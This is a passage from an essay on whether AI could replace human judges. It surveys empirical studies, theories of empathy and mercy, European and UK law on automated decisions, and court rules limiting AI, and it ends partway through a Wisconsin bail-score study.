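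Andreas Glöckner, in *The Irrational Hungry Judge Effect Revisited* (2016), found another possible cause. Favourable rulings took longer than refusals, so if a judge with ten minutes left before lunch puts off a case that looks long, the last rulings before the break will mostly be quick refusals. Glöckner's simulations showed that this alone could produce a good part of the drop. Judges may still get harsher when they're tired, but we can't tell from the parole study by how much. The identical files from 1974 are much better evidence of human inconsistency, and they don't depend on any theory about hunger.

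### Nobody has tested a full trial

Almost all of these comparisons give the machine a tidy set of facts. No published study seems to test a machine on full live cases, with witnesses who contradict each other, alongside the judges deciding them. The comparisons therefore leave out much of the daily work of judges at first instance.

In a mock trial at the University of North Carolina, ChatGPT, Claude and Grok served as the jury in the case of a fictional 17-year-old accused of helping with a robbery by standing nearby. Law students argued the case live, and software transcribed the testimony for the models. According to the UNC School of Law's *AI Jury Finds Teen Not Guilty in Mock Trial*, all three voted to acquit after discussing the evidence, because his presence didn't prove that he shared the robber's intent. In the real case behind the exercise, the judge convicted quickly and an appeal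 court upheld the conviction.

One case can't show that the models were too soft or that the judge was too hasty. The appeal doesn't prove the judge right, since appeal courts rarely overturn findings of fact. The main issue was also what to infer from the boy's presence, a task that suits a language model better than deciding which of two witnesses is lying.

Judges also have to run hearings. In *Chinese Court Simulation with LLM-Based Agent System* (2025), language models played every role in a criminal trial, and evaluators compared the results with real court records. The simulated judge was good at telling the lawyers which issues to focus on, but did worst at keeping cross-examination within the law. In one case, the real judge had a statement handed back to the defendant so he could check it. The simulated judge missed the problem, and the simulated prosecutor asked leading questions.

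A program that reads a transcript also can't hear the witness's voice or see their face. This may matter less than lawyers think. Charles Bond and Bella DePaulo, in *Accuracy of Deception Judgments* (2006), pooled about 200 studies and found that people told lies from truth 54 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. If judges are no better than that, the driver who says the cyclist had no lights gains little from having a judge watch him say it. But he might lose the follow-up question a good judge asks when an answer doesn't fit the map.

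Courts could compare machines with judges without letting a machine decide anything. A program could follow a few thousand trials and record its own findings of fact in secret while the judges decided as usual. In a small number of those cases, conclusive evidence would turn up later, such as dashcam footage showing whether a cyclist's lights were on. Researchers could then count how often the program and the judges had each been right.

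## Empathy, mercy and insight

A program could match judges on every test of fact and prediction and still lack what Vos and Lord Sumption want from a judge. Both of them talk about empathy, but the word covers at least three things, which Wenger, Cameron and Inzlicht (2026), in *People choose to receive human empathy despite rating AI empathy higher*, separate as follows:

- Perspective taking means working out what another person thinks or feels.
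- Experience sharing means feeling some of it too.
- Empathic concern, or compassion, means caring about the person's suffering and wanting to reduce it.

People can have empathy, mercy or insight without having the others. A con man is often very good at working out what his victims feel but has no wish to spare them. A nurse can care about a patient in pain without being in pain herself.

Insight, which Vos lists alongside empathy, is the ability to see what matters in a case that the rule-makers did not foresee. Mercy means punishing somebody less than they deserve. The philosopher Ransome notes that this seems to conflict with justice, which fits the penalty to the crime. Lawyers often use "mercy" more loosely. If a thief gets a shorter sentence because she was desperate and therefore less to blame, the reduction is mitigation rather than mercy, because she is still getting what she deserves.

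### Remorse, last words and a child's wishes

Courts in England and many other countries can shorten a sentence if the offender is sorry, so judges have to decide whether the remorse is real. According to The Indiana Lawyer's *AI latest technological frontier impacting judiciary*, John Roberts, the Chief Justice of the United States, does not believe that machines can fully replace the key people in a courtroom. One example in his report for 2023 was judging whether a defendant is sincere, which he thought could depend on a shaking hand. Hands shake for many reasons, though, and Susan Bandes, an American law professor, wrote in *Remorse and Criminal Justice* (2016) that there was no evidence that anyone can assess remorse accurately in a courtroom.

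American judges often hear remorse directly, because defendants have a right to speak before sentencing, called allocution. Newton, in the *Richmond Journal of Law and Technology*, traces the right to 1689, when an English death sentence could be reversed if the judge had not asked the prisoner whether he had anything to say. Prisoners could then raise specific legal points, such as a pardon, a pregnancy or mistaken identity. US federal judges must now address every defendant personally before sentencing. Most states also recognise the right, though a Maryland court held that the judge does not have to tell the defendant about it.

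A machine could serve the original purpose well, since it would only have to check for a pardon. The modern purpose is harder to define. Justice Felix Frankfurter wrote in 1961 that even the best lawyer may not be able to speak for a defendant as he might, "with halting eloquence, speak for himself". Newton thinks that speaking brings out a defendant's humanity, and that defendants who get to speak will not feel that a risk score defines them. That may be too hopeful, because a defendant who talks for five minutes and then gets the sentence the software recommended could feel worse than if nobody had asked him to speak.

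Family judges have to understand people who may not say what they mean. When a court in England decides where a child will live, the Children Act 1989 makes the child's welfare its paramount consideration and requires the judge to consider the child's wishes and feelings in light of her age and understanding. A seven-year-old who says she wants to live with her father may mean it, or she may say it because she has seen him cry when she leaves. Judges seldom find this out themselves. A social worker usually talks to the child and writes a report, which a program could also use.

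### A bookkeeper and her son

In a hypothetical case, a bookkeeper pleads guilty to taking £40,000 from a small firm over two years. She is the only carer of her nine-year-old son, who has severe epilepsy.

The court first needs to know how much she took, when, and what she did with it. A program could get this from the bank records in seconds. She says she was behind with the rent, and the program could show that the first £9,000 went to her landlord but much of the rest paid for holidays. This is useful evidence about her motives, and nobody had to feel what she felt to find it.

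She has also written a letter of apology. A chatbot could have written it, so judges can learn less from such letters than they could ten years ago. Her decision to sell her car and repay £5,000 before the police called is better evidence of remorse. A machine could use that fact as easily as a judge could, because it is in the file.

Suppose a mother facing prison is the sole carer for a son who has seizures. English sentencing guidelines list being a sole or primary carer as a mitigating factor. A program could summarise what tends to happen to children whose mothers go to prison, and it could ask who would look after the boy and whether they would know what to do if he had a seizure at night. But it could not dread the answer, as a judge who has sat up with a sick child might.

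Now suppose the firm belongs to the boy's grandmother, the only relative who could take him in. If the bookkeeper goes to prison, the victim of the fraud will have to bring up the offender's son. No guideline deals with this. It takes insight to see that it matters and that somebody should ask the grandmother what she wants. A language model might well make the connection if both facts were in the papers. But the papers may name only a limited company, and the judge may learn of the family tie by noticing an elderly woman in the public seats trying to keep the boy quiet.

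Suppose, finally, that the bookkeeper still deserves a year in prison after all the mitigation. The judge suspends the sentence, so the bookkeeper goes to prison only if she offends again or breaks the conditions. A program could choose the same sentence and print the same words.

### Whether a judge has to feel anything

In his Durham speech, *Keynote speech by the Master of the Rolls*, Vos (2025) said that machines "cannot actually show mercy or sympathy" because they cannot have human emotions. *The Case for Mercy in Policing and Corrections* supports him by defining mercy as leniency prompted by compassion, which only somebody capable of compassion can show. On that definition, the program did not show the bookkeeper mercy, although she is still at home with her son and would probably accept that outcome.

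The law has no test for what judges feel. A judge might stop feeling anything at sentencing hearings but still ask the right questions and pass the right sentences, out of habit and principle. No appeal court would overturn her sentences for her numbness. We accept the same lack of feeling in surgeons, and may even prefer it. So in any single case, a judge seems able to do justice without feeling anything, as long as she responds fittingly.

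Still, feeling may be how most people learn to respond appropriately. The numb judge knows to ask about seizures at night because such things once upset her, and a person who had never been upset might not think to ask. This is a good reason to want judges with ordinary human feelings, but a weaker reason to reject a machine, which might learn to ask the same question in another way. A court could test whether it did.

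### Empathy for the person in front of you

The psychologist Paul Bloom argued in *Against Empathy* (2016) that sharing other people's feelings often makes moral decisions worse. People share feelings more readily with those who are attractive, familiar or similar to themselves, and with one person they can see than with a hundred they can't. He cites an experiment by C. Daniel Batson and colleagues about Sheri, a ten-year-old girl on a waiting list for medical treatment. When the researchers asked people to imagine how Sheri felt, most moved her ahead of children who had a stronger claim.

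The bookkeeper's son could have the same effect. A judge who sees him fidgeting in the public seats may spare his mother jail, then jail another carer that afternoon because her daughter was at school and the judge never saw her. How sympathetic the defendant seems may also matter, as in the war crimes experiment, where sympathy swayed the judges but not GPT-4o.

Bloom objects mainly to experience sharing. He thinks people should care about others and use reason to decide how to help them. A machine would come close to what he recommends, apart from the caring, if it worked out what everyone in the case felt, shared none of those feelings and gave each person's interests their proper weight. Bloom has co-written a defence of empathic AI, although Wenger and colleagues cite another of his essays on the sceptical side.

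Martha Nussbaum, an American philosopher, gives emotion more credit. In *Compassion the philosophical debate*, she criticises a US Supreme Court justice who defended jurors' sympathy but conceded that it was emotional, as if this made it less rational. She thinks compassion contains judgments, for example that somebody's suffering is serious and that they did not bring it on themselves. A judge can check whether these judgments are right. Justice Clarence Thomas has objected that appeals to a defendant's deprived childhood do not give people enough credit for their own choices. This is a disagreement about whether the compassion is deserved, which Nussbaum thinks people can argue about rationally. Her account answers Bloom only if judges check their compassion in this way, and a judge who hears thirty cases in a morning may not do so.

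### Kind words from a machine

Ovsyannikova, Oldemburgo de Mello and Inzlicht (2025), in *Third-party evaluators perceive AI as more compassionate than expert humans*, ran four experiments to test how people react to machine-written sympathy. The 556 participants read short accounts of good and bad experiences, each followed by one reply from GPT-4 and one from a person. In the third experiment, the human replies came from trained volunteers on a Toronto crisis line. On a five-point scale, participants rated GPT-4's replies 0.83 points more compassionate when they did not know who had written each one, and 0.38 points more when they did.

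These participants were rating replies to somebody else. In *AI can help people feel heard* (2024), the people who received the messages also felt more heard when AI wrote them than when a human did, and the AI was better at detecting their emotions. But they felt less heard once they realised a message had come from AI.

*Comparing the value of perceived human versus AI-generated empathy* (Rubin, Li and colleagues, 2025) isolated the effect of believing that a reply came from a person. In nine studies with 6,282 people, AI wrote the replies, but the researchers told some participants that a person had written them. Participants found the replies more empathic and supportive when they thought a person had written them, mainly when the replies stressed shared feeling and care. If the same is true of judgments, the bookkeeper would value a machine's statement that it understood why she fell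 behind with her rent almost as much as a judge's, but a machine's statement that it was sorry for her would mean less to her than the same words from a judge.

When people can choose, they lean slightly towards humans. Wenger and colleagues let participants pick a human or an AI reply each time, knowing which was which. Across four studies, participants picked the human between 57 and 62 per cent of the time, yet rated the AI's replies as more empathic when they chose them. In the last study, participants described events from their own lives, and about a quarter of them chose AI most of the time. Workplace Insight's *People put a value on human connection* reported that participants in research by Rubin and colleagues would wait days or weeks for a human reply rather than get one from a chatbot at once, though courts take much longer than that.

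A judge who uses text written by AI may lose the advantage of seeming more empathic than a machine. In *Influence of believed AI involvement on the perception of digital medical advice*, people rated medical advice as less empathic when it was labelled as written by AI. They rated advice labelled as written by a human and AI together no higher than advice labelled as written by AI alone.

None of these experiments took place in a court. Whoever or whatever wrote the replies had no power over the people who read them, whereas a judge may follow kind words with a prison sentence. Nobody knows whether a bookkeeper on her way to prison would value a sympathetic paragraph from a machine or find it insulting. A court could avoid part of the problem by not letting the software claim to have feelings. A program could truthfully write "The court has considered that your son will have nobody at home"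 if it had taken this into account.

### What a quirk is worth

In the Durham speech, Vos also said that people value "the idiosyncratic qualities that define our humanity". He offered no evidence for this, and people may value such qualities in their friends without wanting them in whoever sentences them to prison.

Unpredictability can't be valuable in itself. Developers can make a language model less predictable by changing one setting, and a judge could become even less predictable by rolling dice, but neither change would improve the decisions. Some human quirks are plainly bad. *Algorithms, Impartiality, and Judicial Discretion* gives the example of a judge who passes a harsher sentence because the defendant made her angry. Her anger gives her a reason that nobody else shares, and a program would not get angry.

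*Sentencing Disparity and Artificial Intelligence* argues that making sentences more uniform is not always an improvement, because a program that copies average practice can remove just sentences along with unjust ones. A program that gave everyone the just sentence would still be better than disparity.

The best case for idiosyncratic judges comes from appeals. In 1951, the English judge Alfred Denning argued that accountants who carelessly prepare a company's accounts should be liable to an investor who they know will rely on those accounts. His two colleagues outvoted him, but in 1963 the House of Lords, then the highest court, decided that he had been right. A program that looked for the answer best supported by earlier cases would probably have joined the majority in 1951. Denning's idiosyncrasy did some good because he published his reasons and later judges could accept or reject them.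 The law gets no such benefit when an eccentric judge adds two years to a burglar's sentence.

Judges may also decide differently from other judges because they have noticed something, and the New York bail study provides a rough check on how often this helps. Kleinberg and his colleagues trained a second program to predict the judges' decisions instead of the defendants' behavior. According to *Man and machine* (2026), a review of research on AI and judges, this program reduced crime more than the judges' real decisions did. It copied the judges' usual response to the facts in the file but left out whatever else influenced them on the day, such as a defendant's manner. If those impressions had mostly been insight, leaving them out would have made the decisions worse. *Man and machine* concludes that judges give too much weight to whatever stands out and often respond to noise.

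This should worry anyone who trusts a judge's feel for a defendant. However, the study covers hundreds of thousands of bail decisions, most of them routine, and measures only a single outcome. A judge who had one real insight in every 500 cases would barely change the average, and insight matters most in unusual cases.

### Programming mercy

*The Compassionate Computer Algorithms, Sentencing, and Mercy* (2023), a book chapter by Dagan and Baron, tries to fit mercy into sentencing software. It distinguishes "justice" mercy from "pure" mercy. Justice mercy adjusts a punishment that would be unusually harsh for a particular offender, such as prison for a dying man. People can write this kind of mercy as a rule for a deductive program to apply. Pure mercy departs from justice and is unpredictable. Dagan and Baron think software could incorporate it mainly through an inductive program, which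 learns from earlier cases.

It is hard to see how the inductive program could learn mercy from judges' past decisions. If judges have mostly spared young mothers, the program will learn to spare them too, and each young mother can then claim a lighter sentence as a right. If the judges' mercy follows no pattern, the program can learn only how often it happens. It might then let off one offender in fifty at random, which would be lenient, though few people would call it merciful.

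Perhaps courts should do without pure mercy. *Mercy in Context* quotes the philosopher Jeffrie Murphy, who called mercy a vice and a product of "morally dangerous sentimentality". It also cites Dan Markel, who argued that mercy to one offender breaks a basic norm of fair dealing. If two bookkeepers stole the same amount and deserve the same year in prison, but a judge shows mercy to one and sends him home, the other can reasonably ask why. A machine that could not show mercy would at least avoid this unequal treatment.

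Nussbaum (1993), in *Equity and Mercy*, defends mercy by tying it to insight. The Greek word *epieikeia* meant both leniency and equity, which for Aristotle was the correction of a general law in a case its makers had not foreseen. Nussbaum thinks the two meanings are connected. A judge who follows an offender's life closely, as a reader follows a character in a novel, usually finds obstacles that make the crime easier to understand, and so becomes gentler. On this view, the two bookkeepers may get different sentences because their lives differ in ways the guidelines do not cover.

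Nussbaum's account of mercy supports the use of machines up to a point. Language models are trained on more novels than any judge has time to read, and a model could write a detailed and sympathetic description of a defendant's life. But Nussbaum's merciful judge, drawn partly from the Roman philosopher Seneca, also recognises her own faults. This is close to role reversibility, the idea that those who judge should also be liable to be judged. A language model has no experience of falling behind with the rent, or of other pressures a defendant may have faced.

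Only someone entitled to let the bookkeeper off can show mercy. The firm's owner can forgive the debt because the money was hers, but her accountant can't. Similarly, only the community, or somebody acting for it, can give up a punishment that the community is owed. *Justice by Algorithm* makes a similar argument about blame. A legislature can give up punishments in advance, as it does when it grants an amnesty to thousands of people it has never met. Parliament could order a sentencing program to send sole carers home whenever they would otherwise get a year or less. The program would then only be carrying out Parliament's mercy. But such a rule would help only the kinds of offender Parliament had in mind, and Parliament is unlikely to have thought of a fraud victim who would have to bring up the offender's son.

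## What the law reserves for human judges

Laws already in force partly determine whether Parliament could hand sentencing to a program. Legislators wrote most of them before any program could judge a case, so they seldom explicitly require a human judge. Lawyers have to argue the question from wording chosen for other reasons.

### Article 6, word by word

In Europe the argument is mostly about article 6 of the European Convention on Human Rights, a 1950 treaty that binds 46 countries, including the UK. The article entitles anyone who faces a criminal charge or a dispute over civil rights to a fair and public hearing before an "independent and impartial tribunal established by law". In October 2025 Vos said that probably one of the most critical legal questions of the day is whether a machine's decision can count as the decision of such a tribunal.

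Vos's own view has shifted. In November 2024 he was not sure that article 6 covered the matter, since tests might one day show that a machine decides fairly and impartially. By May 2025 he thought a machine was probably not a tribunal under article 6, though he could see both sides. In August 2026 he said that a machine probably never could be one, and that some people disagree with him.

The European Court of Human Rights judges independence by how a tribunal's members get their posts, how long they keep them, what protects them from outside pressure, and whether the tribunal looks independent. In *Findlay v United Kingdom* (1997), a British soldier complained about his court martial. The officer who convened it had chosen its members from among his subordinates, had close links with the prosecution, and had to confirm the sentence before it took effect. The court held that the tribunal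 was not independent.

A ministry that bought a judging program, wrote its instructions and could replace it at any time would look a lot like that officer, especially in asylum appeals, where the government is one of the parties. The program's supplier might also influence its decisions. Sharp warned in a lecture that judges need freedom from "hidden dependencies that shape the answer", according to The Justice Gap's *Senior judge warns of dangers of ‘gradual drift’ towards AI justice*. In *AI and the Judicial System*, Niall (2025), the Chief Justice of the Australian state of Victoria, similarly saw a threat to judicial independence in confidential algorithms that nobody can examine.

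A government could deal with much of this by giving an independent body of judges control of the program, publishing the instructions, and forbidding changes to the software while a case is under way. A machine could meet these conditions, though they are demanding.

Vos objects instead that a machine can only mimic independence because its training always dictates its response. He concedes that upbringing and education shape people too, but distinguishes machines on the ground that they cannot feel mercy or sympathy. Strasbourg's tests of independence, however, are about pressure, not feelings. Nobody would conclude that the government controlled a judge just because she felt nothing.

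To decide whether a judge was impartial, the Strasbourg court asks whether she was personally biased, which it presumes she wasn't unless there is proof, and whether an onlooker would have good reason to doubt her. A program has no personal ties to witnesses, but it may have learned a prejudice from old cases. A court could hardly extend the presumption to untested software, so a government would need results from a test like Volokh's check for racial prejudice. Even then, an onlooker would have good reason to doubt the program if the claimant was suing the company that built the model. Apart from cases like that, impartiality is probably the easiest of the three requirements for a machine to satisfy.

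A legislature could try to meet the "established by law" requirement by passing an Act that creates a machine court, and Vos expects that some eventually will. But a case about Iceland's new court of appeal makes the requirement harder to meet. In *Ástráðsson v Iceland* (2020), a man convicted of driving offences complained about one of his appeal judges, whom the justice minister had chosen over candidates ranked higher by an expert committee. The Strasbourg court found a breach of article 6, and added that the idea of a tribunal implies judges chosen on merit, with the technical competence and moral integrity for the job.

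A language model might pass an exam in technical competence, but it is hard to know what would count as moral integrity in a program. This seems a better argument for Vos's conclusion than his own argument about emotions. Still, the judges in the Icelandic case were worried about politicians interfering in appointments and were not asked about machines. An older definition, from *Belilos v Switzerland* (1988), suits a machine better because it describes a tribunal by its function, which is to decide matters within its competence on the basis of legal rules, after following a set procedure. The Strasbourg court does not seem to have decided which approach would apply to software.

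### Deciding without being a tribunal

Lord Sales has suggested how machines could make legal decisions under article 6 without being tribunals themselves. He argued that the European Court of Human Rights already accepts decisions by specialist administrators if a court supervises them properly, Hilborne reported. He also pointed out that people can waive some article 6 rights.

In *Bryan v United Kingdom* (1995), a planning inspector upheld an order that a farmer demolish two buildings. The inspector was not independent, because a minister could remove him from the case at any time. But the farmer could appeal to the High Court on points of law, and the European Court of Human Rights held that the procedure as a whole satisfied article 6. If a machine replaced the inspector, a government could argue that the right of appeal still made the procedure as a whole satisfy article 6.

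That argument has limits that affect the welfare cases on Sales's list. In *Tsfayo v United Kingdom* (2006), a woman lost housing benefit because a review board did not believe her reason for claiming late. The board included councillors from the council that would have paid part of the money, and the High Court could not rehear the evidence about her honesty. The Strasbourg court found a breach, partly because deciding whether to believe her took no special expertise. A machine might therefore be allowed to decide how high a house extension can go, but it might be allowed to decide whether a claimant is lying only if a judge can re-examine the facts.

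Vos has also raised the possibility that, if a machine cannot be a tribunal, article 6 may be breached whenever machine learning informs a judge's decision. That seems to go too far, because the requirement to be a tribunal applies to whoever decides the case. Judges rely on doctors' reports and law clerks' research, and neither the doctor nor the clerk has to be a tribunal.

A Strasbourg ruling against machine judges would bind the UK as a treaty obligation, but if an Act of Parliament breached the Convention, British courts could only declare it incompatible, not strike it down. Vos thinks English courts would need new legislation to switch to machine judges even if article 6 allowed it, because the right to a human judicial decision is so deeply entrenched in the constitution. For now, the firmest obstacle in England may be that Parliament has not passed such legislation.

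Elsewhere, the law's wording sometimes gives stronger grounds for requiring humans. Australia's constitution requires a jury in trials on indictment for federal offences, and Vos found it hard to imagine that a machine could ever count as a jury. The word "jury" is much harder to stretch to cover a machine than "tribunal", but the Australian rule applies to only a small share of what courts do.

### When a score is a decision

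Data protection law deals with automated decisions more directly. Under article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, people have a right not to be subject to a decision based "solely on automated processing" if it has legal effects for them or affects them in a similarly significant way. A court order to pay £32,000 plainly has legal effects. There are three exceptions:

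- The decision is necessary for a contract between the person and whoever is making the decision.
- EU or national law authorises the decision and includes suitable safeguards.
- The person explicitly consents.

A court does not normally have a contract with the people who appear before it, so the first exception rarely applies. The second matters much more, because it lets a legislature set up machine courts as long as it protects the people who use them. Without such a law, Article 22 stops a judge from quietly handing her cases to a program. It protects only individuals, so a company cannot use it to insist on a human judge. Criminal courts mostly come under a separate EU directive, which has a similar rule and requires at least a right to human intervention.

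Marc Clément, a French administrative judge, told Vos that officials could easily get round article 22's ban on automated decisions by letting a machine recommend the answer and having a person adopt it. In December 2023 the EU's Court of Justice made this somewhat harder.

The case began when a lender refused an applicant a loan because of a low score from SCHUFA, a German credit agency. SCHUFA argued that it had only supplied a number and that the lender had made the decision. The court held that producing the score was itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. Otherwise the applicant could have nobody to challenge, because the lender would not know how the agency had reached the score and the agency would deny having decided anything. The court also treated article 22 as a prohibition that applies whether or not anyone invokes it.

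Suppose a civil court used software to recommend damages and the judges almost always awarded the recommended amount. Under the reasoning in SCHUFA, the recommendation might itself count as the decision. But SCHUFA concerned a private lender, and it is not clear how the test would apply to a judge. A judge who awards the recommended amount in 98 cases out of 100 may be drawing strongly on the software, or she may have assessed the damages herself and agreed with it, and the rate of agreement can't show which.

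France has had a stricter rule since 1978, in the data protection law that Vos identifies as the origin of article 22. A French court may not base a decision that involves judging someone's behaviour on automated processing meant to assess aspects of their personality. This applies even when a human judge makes the decision. A French judge could therefore use a program to add up lost wages, but could not base a burglar's sentence on a personality score.

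The UK's Data (Use and Access) Act 2025, by contrast, replaces the UK version of article 22 with rules that generally permit automated decisions, as long as the person affected learns about the decision and can comment on it, contest it and get a human to intervene. A decision counts as solely automated if no human had "meaningful" involvement in it, and merely clicking a button is not meant to count as meaningful.

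The Act keeps tighter limits on decisions that use especially sensitive information, such as health data. A builder's £8,000 claim over kitchen tiles would usually fall under the looser rules, but the cyclist's claim involves medical records, so data protection law makes it harder to automate. Yet Vos thinks personal-injury damages are among the decisions machines could most easily take over. Parliament could authorise machines to decide both kinds of claim, and it would need to do so anyway, because permission to process data automatically does not give a court the power to delegate its judging.

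### High risk, but not banned

The EU's AI Act, which became law in 2024, sorts AI systems by risk. Its high-risk category includes any system meant to help a judicial authority research and interpret facts and law, or apply the law to particular facts. That category excludes purely administrative tools, such as software that removes names from judgments.

High-risk systems are allowed, but their developers have to manage the risks, use suitable training data, keep records and design the systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Under article 14, those people should be able to understand a system's limits, override it and switch it off. They should also be aware of automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without checking it properly.

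The category covers systems that "assist" a judicial authority, and a machine that replaces the judge arguably does not assist anyone. Vos noticed this in 2025 but thought it would be surprising if the category excluded machine decisions. He is surely right that EU legislators did not mean to regulate machines that advise judges but not machines that replace them.

A larger gap concerns what a person has to oversee. An official who monitors a program while it decides a thousand claims, and who can switch it off, is arguably overseeing the system without considering any individual claim. Recital 61 of the Act's explanatory introduction points against this. Under Recital 61, AI may support judges but should not replace them, and "final decision-making must remain a human-driven activity". But recitals do not create binding obligations. Courts use them to interpret the Act's articles, none of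 which expressly bans a machine judge. Anyone challenging one in the EU would do better to start with article 22 of the GDPR or the right to a fair trial.

None of the EU's duties for high-risk AI systems used in courts applies yet. They were due to start in August 2026, but an amending law that took effect on 27 July postponed them to 2 December 2027 (The National Law Review, *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, 2026). Until then, nobody can know how strictly regulators will interpret the requirement for "effective" oversight of a judge's software.

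The Council of Europe, the separate body behind the human rights convention, has mostly relied on general principles. It adopted a convention on AI in 2024, but Vos called it "aspirational" and thought it gave people no new rights over automated decisions. The Council of Europe's guidelines on generative AI in the justice system call for effective human oversight but are not binding. More may follow, since its advisory council of judges (CCJE) was collecting national replies in March 2026 for an opinion on AI in judicial decision making, according to the *Compilation of responses to the questionnaire* (CCJE, 2026).

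### Five court rules

Rules made by courts or judicial councils tend to be more direct. All five in the table go further than the AI Act by barring a machine from deciding a case, but they differ in how much advice a judge may take from one. Kerala's policy covers only the district courts in that southern Indian state.

| Rule | Who made it | May a machine decide? | What software may do |
|---|---|---|---|
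| China, opinion of 2022 | Supreme People's Court | No, however advanced it becomes | Offer suggestions that judges can ignore |
| Colombia, judgment T-323 of 2024 | Constitutional Court | No | Support tasks, if the judge discloses and checks them |
| Kerala, policy of 2025 | High Court | No, and it may not make findings either | Approved tasks such as translation, with checking |
| Brazil, Resolution 615 of 2025 | National Council of Justice | No, a judge must review its work | Draft and recommend, but not predict reoffending |
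| England and Wales, statement of 2026 | Senior judiciary | No | Approved tasks, if the judge checks every output |

China's rule is surprisingly absolute for a country that uses so much AI in its courts. It applies however much the technology improves, so Volokh's competition would be pointless there. But the same opinion encourages courts to develop software that warns when a judgment departs from the usual result in similar cases. A judge is formally free to ignore the warning, though she may feel less free if her superiors can see it too. Zhiyu Li, a law academic at Durham University, told Vos that AI helps Chinese courts decide comparable cases consistently. Consistency is good, but software can steer a judge towards it without formally deciding a case.

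Of the five rules, only Colombia's came out of a dispute about a real judgment. In January 2023 a judge in Cartagena had to decide whether a health insurer could charge an autistic boy's family for his treatment. He ruled for the family, and his judgment included some answers from ChatGPT, which he had asked whether autistic children were exempt from therapy fees. The Constitutional Court held that AI cannot replace a judge in interpreting the facts, weighing the evidence or deciding the case. But it found no breach of due process, because the judge had reached and justified his decision before he consulted the chatbot. It also told the body that runs the judiciary to draw up guidelines.

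Whether the judge reached his decision before consulting ChatGPT is a sensible test, but it was easy to apply only because he had been so open about using it. If he had asked ChatGPT first and left its answers out of the judgment, the family and the insurer would probably never have known.

Brazil's resolution is more permissive about drafting and stricter about prediction. It treats software that reaches conclusions on how the law applies to particular facts, including how much a person's injuries are worth, as high-risk but lawful. It bans systems that assess people's personality or behaviour to predict whether they will reoffend, where a court would use the prediction to justify its decision. A Brazilian judge could therefore use a program to help value the cyclist's wrist injury but could not rely on a tool like COMPAS to sentence the van driver. Some American judges do use COMPAS when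 sentencing. The two countries disagree about which kind of advice is dangerous, and the evidence on accuracy does not show which is right, since predictions are easier to check than damages but also easier to use against a whole group of people.

In Australia, each court and tribunal makes its own rules on AI instead of following a national one, as the president of the Administrative Review Tribunal explained in a speech.

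### The English statement of October 2026

The newest of the five rules is a position statement from Birss, the lead judge for AI in England and Wales and Vos's successor as Master of the Rolls. AI tools "must not determine the outcome of a case" (quoted in Legal Cheek) or displace a judge's reasoning, analysis or discretion. The judge responsible must review, verify and approve every AI output used in judicial work, and remains fully accountable, according to *Judiciary to take "cautious but positive" approach to AI use* (Rose, 2026). Judges may use only approved tools, which must store their data in the UK and have no access to the web.

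The new statement is stricter than the October 2025 guidance it accompanies, at least as Vos described that guidance, which requires judges to check the accuracy of information from AI before relying on it. A judge can't check a suggested deduction of 20 per cent for accuracy the way she can check the date of an accident. Under the new statement, the deduction has to come from her own reasoning and discretion.

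The difficult cases will be tasks that look routine. Baroness Carr, the most senior judge in England and Wales, told peers in June 2026 that the courts were talking about "AI doing the laundry so that judges can do the art", as reported in Legal Cheek's *AI is helping litigants in person draft better submissions* (2026). The courts' pilot projects have covered jobs that sound routine, such as transcription, summaries, chronologies and document analysis. But if a summary of the cyclist's witness statements leaves out the one neighbour who saw her lights on, the tool may have changed the outcome without suggesting one. The rule that judges must verify every output is meant to catch such omissions, but it will work only if the judge goes back to the statements.

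The statement also sets up a steering group as the only route for developing, testing and introducing AI tools, so individual judges are not supposed to introduce their own. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *New Position Statement On Judicial Use Of AI* (2026) notes that the judiciary will keep its position under review. Senior judges could therefore loosen the rules on summaries or drafts without asking Parliament. But if Vos is right about the need for legislation, they could not use a new statement to let a machine decide a case.

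## When a judge signs what a machine proposes

A judge who glances at a machine's draft for a minute and signs it has officially decided the case. England's position statement of October 2026 requires more than a glance, but nobody monitors how carefully the judge reads the draft.

Vos doubts that rules like this will hold under pressure. The argument in his Sydney lecture of August 2026 runs roughly as follows:

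1. A machine can propose a decision in minutes.
2. A judge needs much longer, sometimes days, to check it properly.
3. Whoever pays for the courts plans on the time that the software saves.
4. The judge therefore has too little time to check, and approves what the machine proposed.

The third step goes beyond Vos, who speaks only of "economic and time pressures". Those pressures are most likely to reach judges through a budget. Vos (2026), in *AI in Arbitration*, called machine decisions inevitable in some fields because they will be reliable but cheaper and quicker. A ministry that buys drafting software for that reason will expect each judge to get through more cases. If it left the timetable unchanged, the argument would fail, but the ministry would be paying for software without saving anything.

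Vos imagines a judge with 1,000 proposed decisions in front of her but doesn't say how long she takes to check each one. If she spends 20 minutes on each, checking them all would take about 333 hours, or eleven weeks of six-hour days. At 2 minutes each, it would take about 33 hours, or just over a week.

Suppose that 30 of the 1,000 proposals are wrong, and that the judge would catch 20 of them in the slow check and 5 in the quick one. The slow check takes 300 more hours and corrects 15 more mistakes, so each extra correction takes 20 hours of her time. Now suppose the developers improve the software until only 3 proposals in 1,000 are wrong. If she still catches the same share of mistakes, each extra correction takes 200 hours. As the software improves, the time spent checking it becomes harder to defend, and the judge will go through hundreds of files without finding a mistake. Automation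 bias can naturally develop this way in someone who is neither lazy nor careless.

Vos expects common-law countries to be slow to let AI advise judges on outcomes. But he thinks it possible, perhaps likely, that some judges will be tempted to use language models in ways their guidance forbids.

### A bail score in Wisconsin

The best evidence on what judges do with machine advice comes from Dane County, Wisconsin. At a hearing soon after an arrest there, a court commissioner doing a judge's job decides whether the person can go home on a signed promise or must first deposit cash. From mid-2017 to the end of 2019, commissioners saw the results of a tool called the Public Safety Assessment in a randomly chosen half of hearings. The tool uses the person's age, current charge and criminal history to score the risk of missing court and the risk of committing a new crime, each from 1 to 6. It also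 flags a raised risk of violence. A formula turns the scores into a recommendation for or against cash bail.

Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues (2024), in *Does AI help humans make better decisions?*, analysed 1,891 cases, about 40 per cent of the total. They knew what the tool had recommended even when the commissioner didn't, so they could count how often the commissioner's decision differed from a recommendation the commissioner hadn't seen. The percentages in the table come from their counts.

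| | Recommendation hidden | Recommendation shown |
|---|---|---|
| Tool recommended cash bail | 344 | 335 |
| Commissioner asked for no cash | 195 (57%) | 162 (48%) |
| Tool recommended no cash | 599 | 613 |
| Commissioner demanded cash | 89 (15%) | 70 (11%) |
| All disagreements | 284 of 943 (30.1%) | 232 of 948 (24.5%) |

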